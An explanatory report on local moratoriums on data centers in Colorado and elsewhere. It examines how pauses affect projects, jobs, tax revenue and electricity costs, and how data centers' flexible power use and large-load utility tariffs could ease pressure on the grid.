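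Some of the residents' other worries seem overstated. Jack Faunce, a Flexential vice president, said the data center would use less than 600,000 gallons of water a year, about as much as five Colorado families, and that the company was paying for the upgrades needed to connect it to the grid. His noise estimate is less reassuring. He expects 65 decibels with the generators off, which he compared to city traffic, but Phoenix's agreement with Aligned limits nighttime noise to 45 decibels at the nearest residential property line. How much Flexential's neighbors will hear depends on how far they live from the equipment.

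Douglas County has also offered a full rebate of its equipment tax for up to 35 years to two prospective businesses at a site owned by the data center company EdgeConneX, according to a county incentive letter.

### The legislature's two failed bills

Colorado lawmakers considered one bill to attract data centers and another to regulate them. House Bill 26-1030, which the industry backed, would have exempted data centers from sales tax if they met water efficiency standards. Senate Bill 26-102 would have made data centers with a peak demand above 30 MW report their annual water and energy use and seek renewable energy, on stricter terms than the House bill's. The House bill died on May 7 and the Senate bill on May 11, after talks on a compromise failed. Rocky Mountain Voice counted 238 lobbyists registered with positions on the bills for 221 clients.

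The Senate bill might not have settled either the Denver or the Parker dispute, because Flexential's 22.5 MW is below the bill's threshold and CoreSite's first building probably is too. The bill's sponsors, Senator Cathy Kipp and Representative Kyle Brown, plan to introduce new legislation in 2027. Brown said the local pauses showed the need for "some kind of floor from the state." Phil Weiser, the Democratic nominee for governor, opposed a statewide ban during the campaign but supported more disclosure and protections for utility customers.

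Electricity is the strongest reason for a statewide approach. Data center operator QTS has a 177 MW campus in Aurora that should become one of Xcel's biggest customers, according to Kiowa County Press' *Aurora decides to regulate, but not ban, data centers*. Xcel's Nathan Steele said data centers "pay their own way" (Harford, 2026, *Arapahoe County leaders tour data centers amid community pushback, regulations*). But Xcel has also asked state regulators for new contract requirements for very large customers, according to Hoodline's *Longmont pulls plug on mega data centers* (2026). Steele's claim will be easier to believe if regulators approve terms that protect other customers.

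### Do projects move to the next city?

Opponents of pauses often argue that a developer turned away by one city will build in the next. Aurora, Denver's eastern neighbor, is a good place to test this because it has plenty of industrial land and the state's only hyperscale campus, and it had no pause for six months after Denver's vote.

In August, Aurora's council rejected a six-month data center moratorium 6-5, with the mayor breaking the tie, according to Denver7's *Aurora City Council rejects six month data center ban*. It then voted 7-4 to write standards, including a ban on evaporative cooling, according to Sentinel Colorado's *Aurora City Council rejects data center moratorium*.

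The autumn dispute was about Trident, a data center that Vantage Data Centers wanted to build near homes. In October, the company was looking for another site and asked Aurora to hold off on both the new rules and a pause, according to Harford (2026) in *Trident data center asks Aurora for pause on new regs, moratorium*. The council rejected a pause on October 26 and again on November 9. It adopted one on November 23, as Harford (2026) reports in *Aurora City Council passes data center moratorium through September 2027*. Vantage had given up the site by then.

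Trident is Colorado's closest example of a project that moved, but it is weak evidence for the displacement argument. Vantage was already looking elsewhere a month before Aurora had a pause because of concerns about the nearby neighborhoods, though the threat of a pause may have added to the pressure. It's also unclear whether the project will leave Aurora. Sentinel Colorado's *Another proposed Aurora data center moratorium and Trident relocation rule face vote* (2026) shows that the council was considering a rule on relocating the project days before the pause passed.

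Aurora's moratorium also came too late for the second of the two large projects residents were arguing about. Microsoft's application for a 385,000-square-foot data center entered city review hours before the November 23 vote, according to The Denver Focal's *Microsoft Data Center Application Slips In Hours Before Aurora's Moratorium Vote* (2026). Harford (2026), in *Microsoft moves forward with data center amid new Aurora moratorium and regulations*, confirms that the project is proceeding. If one more council member had supported the August proposal, a six-month pause would have been in force when Microsoft applied.

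Denver's pause doesn't seem to have sent these projects to its neighbors either. Microsoft's building would be twice as large as any that Denver had in March, so the company probably would have preferred Aurora anyway. Flexential is opening in Parker in January, so it must have chosen that location well before Denver's vote. CoreSite already has a campus in Denver, which gives it a good reason to wait for the new rules instead of starting again elsewhere. But these are only a few projects over a few months, and a developer that quietly dropped Denver from its list would leave no public record.

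If a project moved from Denver to Aurora, Denver would lose the property tax, and its residents would escape the noise and generator exhaust. They would still share the effect on power bills, because Xcel serves both cities. Suppose a data center costs Xcel $10 million a year more to serve than it pays in rates, and Xcel spreads the difference evenly over its roughly 1.6 million Colorado electric customers. Each would pay about $6 more a year, whichever city hosts the data center.

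### The case for letting places choose

Different local policies can also be good, because a campus that would be miserable next to homes in Elyria-Swansea might bother very few people on the plains, where the tax revenue could transform a county budget. Logan County, in the rural northeast, lifted its pause in early 2026 after adopting rules for data centers. Officials there expected a proposal worth perhaps $15 billion on land where farmers mostly grow winter wheat, according to the Pagosa Daily Post's *How to View Denver's Proposed Moratorium on Data Centers*. If that project goes ahead, it will be a better argument for local choice than any example from the Denver suburbs.

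Colorado Springs has not paused data centers, but it has been selective about them. In August it issued rules requiring developers to cover infrastructure costs, save water and limit noise. It has also been considering Project Taurus, an AI data center in a former chip factory. But Mayor Yemi Mobolade rejected another project near the airport. Zimmerman (2026) learned of the rejection through an open records request and reported it in *News5 Investigates learns Colorado Springs mayor rejected proposed data center*. Residents didn't know about the decision, so they had little chance to argue for or against it.

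Local choice works best for noise, traffic and land, where most of the burden falls on the community that approves a data center. It works less well for electricity. How well it works for water depends on whether developers disclose how much they will use.

Neighboring governments can also bid against each other. Suppose a data center will be built near Denver with or without a tax break, and would pay its county $500,000 a year in equipment tax. If two counties both offer a full rebate, the winner gives up $17.5 million over 35 years and the area gains no additional project. The winning county may still benefit because it collects the tax on the land and building, so each county has a reason to bid.

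Pauses in Denver and Aurora should weaken this competition, because developers have fewer places to choose from and the remaining counties can ask for more. On November 9, Aurora's council also advanced a proposed ban on tax incentives for data centers. Council member Alison Coombs objected that the council already votes on every sales and use tax incentive (Harford 2026, *Aurora data center tax-incentive ban advances amid another failed push*). A ban would still help Aurora negotiate, since a developer would gain less by telling the city that Douglas County had offered a rebate.

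## What pauses do to projects, jobs and local revenue

When a local government pauses or refuses a data center, the developer may cancel the project, delay it, move it or redesign it. If the project is exempt, it may go ahead unchanged. The table gives one example of each outcome. The delay in Denver is the only outcome clearly caused by a pause.

| Outcome | Example | Did a pause apply? | What decided the outcome |
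|---|---|---|---|
| Canceled | Holder Industrial Park expansion, Citrus County, Fla. | No, the pending application was exempt | Developer withdrew after a unanimous advisory vote against it |
| Delayed | CoreSite's later buildings, Denver | Yes | The city's one-year pause |
| Moved | Project Blue, from Tucson's jurisdiction to Pima County's | No | City refused to annex the land |
| Redesigned | Project Blue's cooling system | No | Developer lost access to city water |
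| Unaffected | Nebius campus, Independence, Mo. | No, the project was exempt | Council had already approved it |

### Citrus County and Project Blue

In Citrus County, north of Tampa, the Deltona Corporation asked to rezone more than 1,300 acres from residential to heavy industrial use, with up to 777 acres for data centers. The county adopted its pause in May 2026. According to Tampa Bay 28's *Citrus County moves toward data center pause as concerns grow*, county attorneys said the pause wouldn't cover Deltona's application, which the company had filed before commissioners began discussing one.

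Opponents stopped the project through the ordinary rezoning process. More than 200 residents attended a hearing on June 19 that lasted nearly nine hours, and the planning commission voted unanimously to recommend denial. County commissioners refused to postpone their hearing from July to November. 352Today (2026) reports that Deltona, which had no tenant, withdrew on June 23. The pause may have helped convince the company that it would lose, but the planning commission's vote was a much clearer signal.

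Project Blue is a campus of up to 10 buildings planned for 290 acres outside Tucson. Its developer, Beale Infrastructure, wanted the city to annex the land so the campus could use city water, according to AZ Luminaria's *Tucson City Council rejects Project Blue amid intense community pressure* (2025). The council unanimously refused in August 2025. But Pima County had already approved the rezoning and agreed to sell the land on the condition that the city annexed it. Beale waived that condition, according to Axios' *Controversial Project Blue data center nears final OK from Pima County* (2025), and went ahead under the county's jurisdiction.

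Beale then switched from water cooling to a closed-loop air-cooled system, and Amazon Web Services, the planned operator, withdrew. New Project Media's *ZONING* put the original plan's water needs at 780,000 gallons a day, or about 285 million a year. The owner of the project's wells now has permits to pump about 31 million gallons a year, Kunichoff reports. Tucson's refusal seems to have cut the project's water use by almost 90 percent. However, the remaining water is groundwater, and Beale had planned to bring recycled wastewater to the area.

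It's less clear that the refusal delayed the project. The first building was due to open as early as 2027, according to Western Water's *Tucson rejects $3.6B data center proposal* (2025). Four months after the council's vote, Beale still expected to start operating in 2027. It now says the first phase could be finished by the end of 2028. The loss of Amazon may explain some of the delay, but so could ordinary construction problems.

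Even where a pause clearly applies, as in Denver, it may delay a project by less than its full length. Suppose a building takes 18 months to construct but the utility can't supply power for 30 months. The developer doesn't need to start building for a year, so a one-year pause needn't delay the opening. The research firm Sightline Climate estimated that 30 to 50 percent of the 140 data centers due to open in 2026 would be late, and named power constraints, equipment shortages and community opposition as causes (Hiar, *Data center construction delays grow*, 2026). In February, there was no sign of construction on up to 11 of the 16 gigawatts of capacity due that year, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

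### What the national tallies count

Data Center Watch, a project of the AI company 10a Labs, publishes the largest tally. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) counts projects that local opposition "blocked or delayed," so a project delayed by a few months can appear alongside one that was cancelled. The group sells its project-level data, which makes the count hard to check. Heatmap counts only cancellations that followed local opposition, using press accounts, public records and company announcements (*Local Opposition to Data Centers Explodes in 2026*, 2026). The newest tally, from Relae, covers projects stopped by community pushback, according to McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026).

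| Tally | Period | What it counts | Projects | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | Blocked or stalled | 48 | $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Heatmap | 2025 | Canceled | 25 | 4.7 gigawatts |
| Heatmap | January–March 2026 | Canceled | 20 | $41.7 billion, 3.5 gigawatts |
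| Relae | July–September 2026 | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |

(Relae's total since 2024 appears as $271 million in Johnson (2026), in *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*. That must be a slip for billions, since the third quarter alone came to $64 billion.)

None of these tallies measures the effect of pauses. Relae attributes seven of its 16 cases to formal denials, four to zoning bans and five to developers withdrawing. A pause could have contributed to some of the bans and withdrawals, but a council can deny a single project without one. The largest cancellation in Heatmap's count for early 2026 was a one-gigawatt campus near Port St. Lucie, Florida. The project had lost a planning board vote, and its developers withdrew after Governor Ron DeSantis proposed regulating AI.

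A tally also can't show what would have happened without opposition. Some of the "blocked" projects would have failed anyway for lack of power, money or a tenant. Others go ahead later. A tally in August 2025 could reasonably have listed Project Blue as blocked, but the developer has since cleared the site and drilled wells. Fortune (2026) reports that Saline, Michigan, rejected a $16 billion data center and construction began weeks later.

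SemiAnalysis' audit differed sharply from the other tallies, finding that more than 300 local bans had delayed just three American projects. Most of the gap probably comes from definitions, since SemiAnalysis looked only at the bans themselves, while the other tallies cover every form of local opposition. Its narrower measure is better for judging pauses, although an audit of known projects can't count developers who decided not to apply because of a pause.

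The sums look smaller next to the whole buildout. Heatmap counted 8.2 gigawatts of cancellations from January 2025 to March 2026, about a fifth of the 38 gigawatts that SemiAnalysis expects to come online in 2027 alone. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) compares the 2025 cancellations with a forecast of 106 gigawatts of American data center demand by 2035.

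Comparisons in dollars are less reliable, because a project's announced value can cover many years of construction and equipment, and the developer may never have raised the money. Four quarters like Relae's latest would total $256 billion, about a quarter of the more than $1 trillion that companies worldwide are spending on AI in 2026.

Even so, opposition is widespread enough to matter to developers. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that the second-quarter disputes affected more than half of the large projects that Data Center Watch began tracking that quarter. Contested projects are easier to notice, so the share among all new projects is probably lower. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the number of opposition groups had more than doubled in early 2026, from 396 to 833. By the next count, it had grown only to 843.

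### Construction work and permanent jobs

Developers, construction unions and many chambers of commerce say pauses deprive a community of jobs. Floridian Press' *Citrus County Issues Moratorium on Data Centers to Consider Pros & Cons* quotes a critic of the pause who said the county "loses out on the jobs, investments, and economic growth" that its neighbors are pursuing. In June the county knew of no other data center proposals, so it's hard to identify any jobs it has lost so far.

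The best independent evidence on a typical project comes from JLARC, Virginia's audit commission. It found in 2024 that a 250,000-square-foot data center takes 12 to 18 months to build, with up to about 1,500 construction workers at the peak, and then employs about 50 permanent workers, roughly half of them contractors. Flexential's building in Parker, Colorado, is almost exactly that size and will create 16 jobs, though that figure may leave out contractors.

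Construction is therefore a large part of the work a data center ever provides. A site that averages 750 workers for 18 months provides 1,125 years of work, which 50 permanent jobs would take more than 22 years to match. The unions have good reason to care about these projects, but a pause that ends on time postpones the work rather than eliminating it. Experienced electricians can often find another site in the meantime, though this is harder for an apprentice who can't travel.

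Data center construction work has kept growing nationally. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction jobs exposed to data centers have risen by 319,000 since 2022 relative to broader construction employment, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. The estimate measures how far employment in those kinds of construction has run above its normal trend, not how many people work on data centers, and the work ends when the buildings are finished. The estimate was 212,000 in June, so it rose by half during the months when pauses were spreading fastest. Pauses haven't stopped the growth, though it might have been larger without them.

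### Tax revenue after tax breaks

Data centers can bring a county a lot of tax revenue. JLARC, Virginia's legislative audit commission, found that the industry provided from less than 1 percent to 31 percent of local revenue in five Virginia localities with established data center markets. JLARC estimated that the state, by contrast, got back only about 48 cents for each dollar of sales tax it gave up through its data center exemption.

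That estimate relies on JLARC's 2019 conclusion that 90 percent of the investment wouldn't have come without the exemption. In a 2018 review of studies of business incentives in general, Timothy Bartik, an economist at the Upjohn Institute, estimated that incentives sway between 2 and 25 percent of companies. Data centers are probably more sensitive to incentives than most businesses, because their equipment is expensive and they can locate in many places. But if the right figure is well below 90 percent, the exemption is a worse deal than JLARC estimated.

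The office of Jennifer Allen, a Pima County supervisor who opposed Project Blue, estimated that the state, county and city would lose about $200 million because Arizona exempts data center equipment from tax, according to Tucson Agenda's *RIP Project Blue*. The estimate needs checking because it comes from an opponent, but a revenue forecast that leaves out the exemption is no more reliable.

A city would lose far more tax revenue if a pause drove a data center away than if it only delayed the project. Suppose a data center would pay $5 million a year in local tax for 20 years. At a 4 percent discount rate, those payments are worth about $68 million today. A one-year delay would cost the city $2.6 million of that, while losing the project would cost all of it. If the council could use the year to negotiate 10 percent more tax, the pause would pay for itself as long as the chance of losing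 the project was below about 5 percent. A city that had already waived three-quarters of the tax, as Kansas City's port authority did for Google, would have much less revenue to lose.

Developers also object to the uncertainty. In *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*, Cameron (2026) reports that J.P. Morgan strategist Stephanie Aliaga expects the political backlash to bring longer negotiations, higher costs and further delays. She also noted that efforts to slow construction before the election had been temporary or had "struggled to advance." The objection to uncertainty is most convincing when councils keep renewing a pause. A developer can plan around a six-month pause with a published schedule, especially if the utility needs longer than that to connect the site.

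### Which promises bind a developer

To win approval, developers often offer benefits such as money for schools, sometimes in a community benefit agreement. The offers don't always work. The developers near Port St. Lucie promised to supply their own water and hide the buildings from the road. Heatmap describes a Google project that failed even though the local school district wanted the tax revenue.

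A promise in a presentation or press release usually can't be enforced. It becomes useful once it is in a signed contract, a permit condition or a utility's terms of service, with a penalty for breaking it. In Citrus County, nothing had required Deltona to keep the stronger water protections discussed earlier, and a critic of the project told the planning commission that the company's revised application had dropped them.

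Tucson had a better chance of securing what it was promised. Beale offered to replace at least as much water as it consumed and to spend more than $100 million bringing reclaimed water to the southeast of the city (Beale Infrastructure, 2025). City of Tucson's *Project Blue* shows that a draft development agreement would have set out how the company would replace the water. When the council ended talks, Beale canceled the reclaimed-water plan (Beale Infrastructure, 2025). Council member Nikki Lee had warned that a refusal "removes us from the process entirely and places that responsibility elsewhere."

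The county then had to negotiate with little leverage. Supervisor Matt Heinz wanted Beale to commit formally to air cooling, renewable energy and money for job training before the land sale closed. Beale agreed "to the extent that state law allows it." But Heinz also said that only criminal or fraudulent conduct would justify stopping the sale, so the county couldn't credibly threaten to stop it over these terms. A local government should get its terms in writing before it approves the rezoning or signs the sale contract.

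Promises to pay the full cost of power are easiest to enforce through a large-load tariff, which requires very big electricity customers to accept long contracts and minimum bills. In July 2025, Ohio regulators approved one for the utility AEP Ohio. Large new data centers there must pay for at least 85 percent of the power they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. Data centers' requests for power from AEP Ohio fell from about 30,000 MW before the tariff to about 13,000 MW afterward. Many developers evidently weren't certain enough of their projects to make a binding commitment, which is another reason to be cautious about tallies based on announced plans.

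### A study that could measure the effect

Local governments adopt pauses when developers are interested in building there, so comparing places with and without pauses would give the wrong answer about their effects. In September, Georgia had more local governments considering or adopting pauses than any other state. Atlanta had just passed Northern Virginia in data center construction, according to Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*. Comparing Georgia with other states might therefore suggest that pauses attract data centers.

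*Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (Gutierrez 2026) examines canceled projects such as Project Range in Buckeye, Arizona, and Project Harper in Peculiar, Missouri. Such cases can explain how opponents win, but estimating how often a pause changes the outcome also requires studying projects that survived.

A better study would list every known proposal before the local vote, including its size, zoning, tenant and expected power connection date. It would compare projects in places that narrowly adopted a pause with similar projects in places that narrowly rejected one. Researchers would follow both groups for several years, recording which projects opened, when, where and with what design. They would also need to track projects in neighboring counties, since a project that moves next door is a loss to the town but not to the region. Utility connection requests could reveal some developers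 who left before announcing a project.

If half of proposals normally get built and pauses reduced that to 40 percent, the study would need about 385 projects in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. About 300 local governments had adopted or extended a pause by the autumn of 2026, and many of them had no live application. Detecting a drop from 50 to 30 percent would take only about 90 projects per group. Since data centers take 12 to 18 months to build once work starts, even an effect that large would be hard to confirm before 2028.

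## Making data centers flexible to ease pressure on the grid

Electricity use peaks for only a few hours a year, and utilities build enough power plants and lines to cover those hours. A data center that can cut its use at those times may connect to the grid sooner and need less new equipment. Google, Nvidia and other companies are promoting this ability, known as grid flexibility, while the industry faces a backlash over power bills. Flexibility could hold bills down if regulators enforce it, but it does little for people who object to the noise or the loss of farmland.

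### Why a few hours matter so much

*Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025), found that average demand on 22 large American grids is about 53 percent of the peak. Much of the equipment therefore sits idle for most of the year, but customers still pay for it.

Suppose a grid can serve 10,000 MW, and demand rises above 9,500 MW for only 60 hours a year. New data centers that always draw 500 MW would push the total over the limit in those 60 hours, so the utility would have to build more capacity. If the data centers cut their use enough during those hours, the existing plants could serve them all year.

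Utilities usually assume that a new customer will draw its full power when the grid is most strained. Serving the customer at those times can require new transformers, circuit breakers and transmission lines, which take years to put in place. Norris and colleagues cite utilities with connection delays of up to 7 to 10 years. A customer that agrees to cut its use at peak times may be able to connect before the upgrades are finished, and sometimes the utility can skip them.

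### What the Duke study found

Norris and colleagues used hourly demand from 2016 through 2024 for the 22 grids, which together serve 95 percent of the country's peak demand. They treated each grid's highest summer and winter demand in those years as the most it could serve. They added a constant new load to each grid and calculated how much of that load would have to be cut to stay within those limits. They kept increasing the new load until the average yearly cut reached a chosen share of the energy that load could use.

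| Share of yearly energy cut | New load the grids could add | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76,000 MW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98,000 MW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126,000 MW | 366 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215,000 MW | 1,848 | 4.5 hours |

A 100 MW site running at full load all year uses 876,000 MWh, so a 0.5 percent cut is 4,380 MWh, or about 44 hours of full-load use. The site would spread the cut over 177 hours, reducing its load by about 25 MW on average.

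Some of the cuts would be much deeper than the average. In about 71 of the 177 hours, the new load would have to fall by more than 25 percent, and in about 22 of them by more than half. A data center that can cut its load by at most 25 percent wouldn't be flexible enough on its own.

The 98,000 MW in the table is about two and a half times the capacity that SemiAnalysis expects to come online in 2027. The figure isn't a forecast of what the grid could connect, because the study doesn't model transmission. A region can have plenty of spare power while the line into one suburb is full. The study also leaves out how quickly power plants can start and change their output, and its nine-year averages hide bad years.

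On the other hand, the study doesn't count the extra capacity that planners keep above past peaks, so it may underestimate the room in some places. That reserve is shrinking in PJM's territory. The study found room for 18,000 MW there at a 0.5 percent cut, more than on any other grid, but PJM's December 2025 auction fell about 6,600 MW short of its reliability target.

### What each method costs

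**Delaying computing jobs.** Data centers can often delay AI training by a few hours. Suppose a 100 MW data center earns $1 billion a year. Cutting its computing by 0.5 percent would cost it at most $5 million a year, while waiting another year for a grid connection would cost it $1 billion in revenue. Its developer should prefer the cuts to the wait.

Much of the computing can't wait, though. Norris and colleagues cite an estimate that answering users' requests takes 60 percent of an AI model's yearly energy, compared with 30 percent for training. Companies such as CoreSite and Flexential rent space to other businesses, so they can't simply pause the computers in their buildings, and their contracts often include penalties for interruptions.

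A company with several data centers can send work to a region where power is plentiful. For users' requests, this works better than delay, as long as the other site is close enough to respond quickly. But the company needs spare computers there, and chips that sit idle most of the year are expensive. A heat wave or winter storm can also strain several neighboring grids at once.

**Batteries.** A battery lets the computers keep running while the site draws less from the grid. Covering the full load of a 100 MW data center for four hours takes 400 MWh of storage, which would cost $100 million at an assumed installed price of $250 per kilowatt-hour. Flexential's building in Parker costs about $8.5 million per megawatt, excluding the computers, so at that rate the battery would add about 12 percent to the cost of a 100 MW building. The battery could cover most of the short power reductions in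 the Duke study but not a cold spell lasting several days, and it would have to recharge afterward.

Batteries can also be hard to get approved. Independence, Jackson County and Hillsboro paused battery storage along with data centers.

**On-site generation.** Large data centers already have backup generators, so running them during a cut in grid power requires little new equipment, but it pollutes the air nearby. Federal standards let a Tier 2 diesel engine, a common type of backup, emit up to 6.4 kilograms of nitrogen oxides and hydrocarbons per MWh. If such engines replaced the full 4,380 MWh, they could emit up to 28 metric tons of these pollutants a year, often on hot afternoons when smog forms most easily. Engines that meet the stricter Tier 4 standard would emit about 3 tons of nitrogen oxides. Federal air rules and some local agreements, such as Phoenix's waiver for Aligned, restrict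 the use of emergency engines for this purpose.

Some developers plan to generate all their own power. Amazon is developing a 7,600 MW gas-powered data center in West Texas that won't connect to the grid, according to *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026). At full size it would probably emit more carbon than any other site in the country. An off-grid data center doesn't add to the grid's peak demand, but it pays nothing toward the grid's fixed costs. Pomerantz would rather give data centers faster grid access on terms that benefit other customers, which seems better for the public.

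Data centers can keep running during periods of high demand if other customers are paid to use less power. In October, Google signed an agreement with Voltus, which coordinates small power sources and customers who can reduce their use. Knox (2026), in *Google signs deal with Voltus to pay consumers to cut back energy*, reports that the two companies plan a 1,000 MW "virtual power plant." This frees up capacity only if another program wasn't already paying those customers to cut back.

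### From 256 chips to a whole campus

The best-documented field test of delaying AI jobs took place in Phoenix in May 2025. Emerald AI, a startup that sells software for controlling data centers' power use, ran it with Oracle, Nvidia, the local utility Salt River Project and the Electric Power Research Institute. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun et al., 2025) reports that a cluster of 256 AI chips cut its power use by 25 percent for three hours on each of two high-demand days.

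The software sorted jobs by how much delay their users could accept. Some jobs couldn't slow down, while others could lose up to 10, 25 or 50 percent of their average speed over several hours. The software then slowed the chips, paused jobs or gave them fewer chips. It reduced power over 15 minutes and restored it just as gradually, so the cluster didn't create a new peak when the event ended.

The team ran 33 experiments with 212 jobs and reported that every one met its power target without breaking a performance limit. In one experiment, which reenacted a 2020 California grid emergency, the software cut power by 15 percent and then by another 10.

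The test's weakness is its small size. At about 400 watts each, 256 chips draw roughly 0.1 MW, so a 25 percent cut saves about as much power as 13 homes with a peak demand of 2 kilowatts each. The team measured power at the chips, not at the building's meter, which would include cooling. It also chose the mix of jobs and which ones could slow down. A commercial operator would have to persuade paying customers to accept those delays.

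A 96 MW data center in Manassas, Virginia, would be a much better test because its power demand would be nearly a thousand times that of the Phoenix cluster. Nvidia, Emerald AI and their partners announced it in October 2025 and planned to open it in 2026.

Cryptocurrency miners have already made large cuts in power use at full scale. Norris and colleagues describe a Texas miner that at times reduced its demand by 95 percent and in one month earned more from cutting power than from mining bitcoin. Miners can stop almost instantly because no user is waiting for an answer, so their cuts are little evidence of what a data center that runs a chatbot or a bank's website could do.

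### What the industry proposes

In September 2026, Google, Nvidia and Emerald AI launched the AI Energy Management Alliance. Its 20 members include the AI company Anthropic, the utility National Grid and the power producer Constellation. The group wants regulators to connect data centers to the grid faster if they can reliably cut demand (Harder, 2026, *Tech giants launch flexible-power coalition for data centers*). Google has committed to 1,000 MW of such cuts through agreements with utilities. Tyler Norris, the Duke study's lead author, now works for Google on energy markets.

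Public concern about bills gives the companies a strong reason to make this offer. Harder cites a poll in which 84 percent of Americans were concerned about data centers' effect on local electricity prices. More than three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans wanted developers to pay for the grid upgrades their data centers need.

Three days after the midterms, Madaeni (2026) argued in *Data centers don't need special treatment to get power faster* that projects should have a clearer path to power if their demand is predictable and controllable and they offer financial security. Madaeni runs Verse, an energy software company that could benefit from such rules.

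Emerald AI's chief executive, Varun Sivaram, told Harder that a data center should get a faster or larger connection only if its cuts are "verifiable and enforceable." That is the right condition, and the penalty for not cutting has to be large enough to enforce it. The 100 MW data center that earns $1 billion a year makes about $1,140 for each MWh it uses, so a smaller penalty would give its operator a reason to keep running. A switch that lets the utility disconnect the site would be more dependable than a small fine.

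The terms for flexible operation are still unsettled. *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* (Trabish, 2026) reported that in June both data centers and utilities were looking for common operating guidelines. A useful agreement would have to specify how much notice the utility gives, how often it can require cuts in power use and how long the cuts can last.

### Which complaints flexibility answers

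| Complaint | What flexibility could change | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Higher electric bills | Less new plant and equipment for peak hours | Fuel costs and any upgrades the site still needs |
| Blackouts | Data centers cut their use before homes lose power | Local lines that are already full |
| Water | Slightly less cooling during cuts | Nearly all of the year's water use |
| Noise | Quieter cooling for a few hours, if computers slow down | The hum for the rest of the year, plus any generators |
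| Air pollution | Less need for the grid's least efficient plants | More local exhaust if the site burns diesel or gas |
| Farmland and views | Nothing | The whole campus, perhaps with batteries added |

Electricity bills are the most common worry, so flexibility addresses a large part of the opposition. At PJM's capacity price for the year starting in June 2025, needing 25 MW less capacity would save about $2.5 million a year. Lowering PJM's forecast of peak demand would bring a larger benefit, because the forecast helps set the capacity price everyone pays. For that to happen, PJM would have to trust the data center's promise enough to leave those 25 MW out of its forecast.

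Flexibility could also let companies build more data centers sooner, which is why they want it. Residents who don't want a campus nearby may oppose it for that reason.

Flexible connections would also make local pauses matter more. If the utility needs years to supply power, a one-year pause may not delay a data center's opening at all. If a flexible connection brings power within a year, the same pause delays the opening by 12 months. Developers would then have more to lose from a pause, which would give councils more bargaining power.

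### Evergy's terms for large customers

Large-load tariffs help protect other customers if a data center closes early or never reaches its planned size, a risk that flexibility doesn't address. Evergy, Kansas City's main electric company, has these tariffs in both Kansas and Missouri. The Kansas terms in its *Large Load Power Service* (2025) apply to new sites that expect to reach 75 MW and to existing customers that expand by that much.

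A customer commits to reserving power for at least 12 years, plus up to five years to build up to full use. Each month it pays demand charges on at least 80 percent of the power it reserved for that year, even if it uses less. In Kansas, those charges are $22.985 per kilowatt in the four summer months and $20.817 in the other eight. A data center that reserves 100 MW would owe at least $20.7 million a year in demand charges alone.

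A customer that ends its contract early must give Evergy 36 months' notice and pay an exit fee equal to its minimum bill for every month left in the contract, or for 12 months if that is longer. With five years left, the demand charges in that fee would come to about $103 million. If the customer gave only one year's notice, it would owe about $83 million more, because Evergy charges double the minimum bill for each missing month of notice. Evergy must make reasonable efforts to reduce the exit fee, for example by finding another customer for the power.

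Evergy also requires collateral equal to two years of minimum bills, though companies with strong credit can provide less. Missouri's terms are similar, but the notice period is 24 months, according to the Missouri Public Service Commission's *Utility Tariffs for Large Load Customers in Missouri*.

The Sierra Club's *Missouri Regulators Approve Consumer Protection Plan for Evergy Customers* (2025) reports that negotiations raised the minimum contract length from 10 years to 12. Every party to the Kansas case agreed to the tariff. The Missouri commission's staff and the state's consumer advocate didn't support it in that state, according to Southwest Ledger's *Missouri passes rules, costs for data centers and large power users*.

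The terms greatly reduce the risk of unpaid costs but don't eliminate it. Utilities often recover the cost of a gas plant over 30 years or more. If a data center leaves after its 12 to 17 years, Evergy's other customers could still be paying for a plant built largely to serve it.

The main charge also gives a data center little reason to be flexible, because Evergy bases it on the customer's own highest 15 minutes of use in the month, whenever they occur. A site that cuts its use on the hottest afternoon but runs at full power that night pays the same demand charge. Evergy therefore offers a separate demand response program for large customers that can help reduce its peaks, according to an Evergy brochure (2026).

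Other states are adopting large-load tariffs too. *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) reports that the public backlash, changing state policies and the way utilities make money are complicating the effort. Utilities earn a return on the equipment they build, so a customer that helps them avoid building it can reduce their profits.

### Mandatory cuts in Texas

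In 2025, Texas Senate Bill 6 made some power cuts mandatory for customers of 75 MW or more that connect after December 31, 2025. These customers must have equipment that lets the utility cut their power when ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, orders rolling blackouts. In an emergency, ERCOT can also tell sites with enough backup generation to use it or reduce their demand.

Data centers that cut their power use when blackouts are imminent give homes better protection in a crisis like the February 2021 winter storm, when millions of Texans lost power. Cutting use only in emergencies does much less to hold down bills, because planners still have to provide enough power for the data centers on an ordinary hot afternoon. Running backup engines during an emergency also exposes neighbors to more exhaust, though most people would accept a few hours of that to keep the heat on.

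Texas has a voluntary option for more regular cuts in power use. Norris and colleagues report that cryptocurrency miners had registered more than 750 MW as "controllable load resources," which ERCOT can turn up or down within agreed limits. New data centers may have to wait to use either system, because Texas stopped new connections until its audit is complete.

### Federal and regional rules

Outside Texas, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates most interstate transmission and wholesale power markets, while states regulate retail service. A data center's grid connection involves both federal and state regulation, which makes it hard to write a single rule on cuts to data centers' power use.

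In June 2026, FERC ordered the six regional grid operators it regulates to justify or change their rules for large customers. FERC also told them to consider services for data centers that can cut their power use, including temporary service while upgrades are under construction, according to Van Ness Feldman's *FERC acts on large load integration*. Commissioner David LaCerte warned that the agency would impose solutions if the operators didn't find their own, Howland (2026) reported in *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*.

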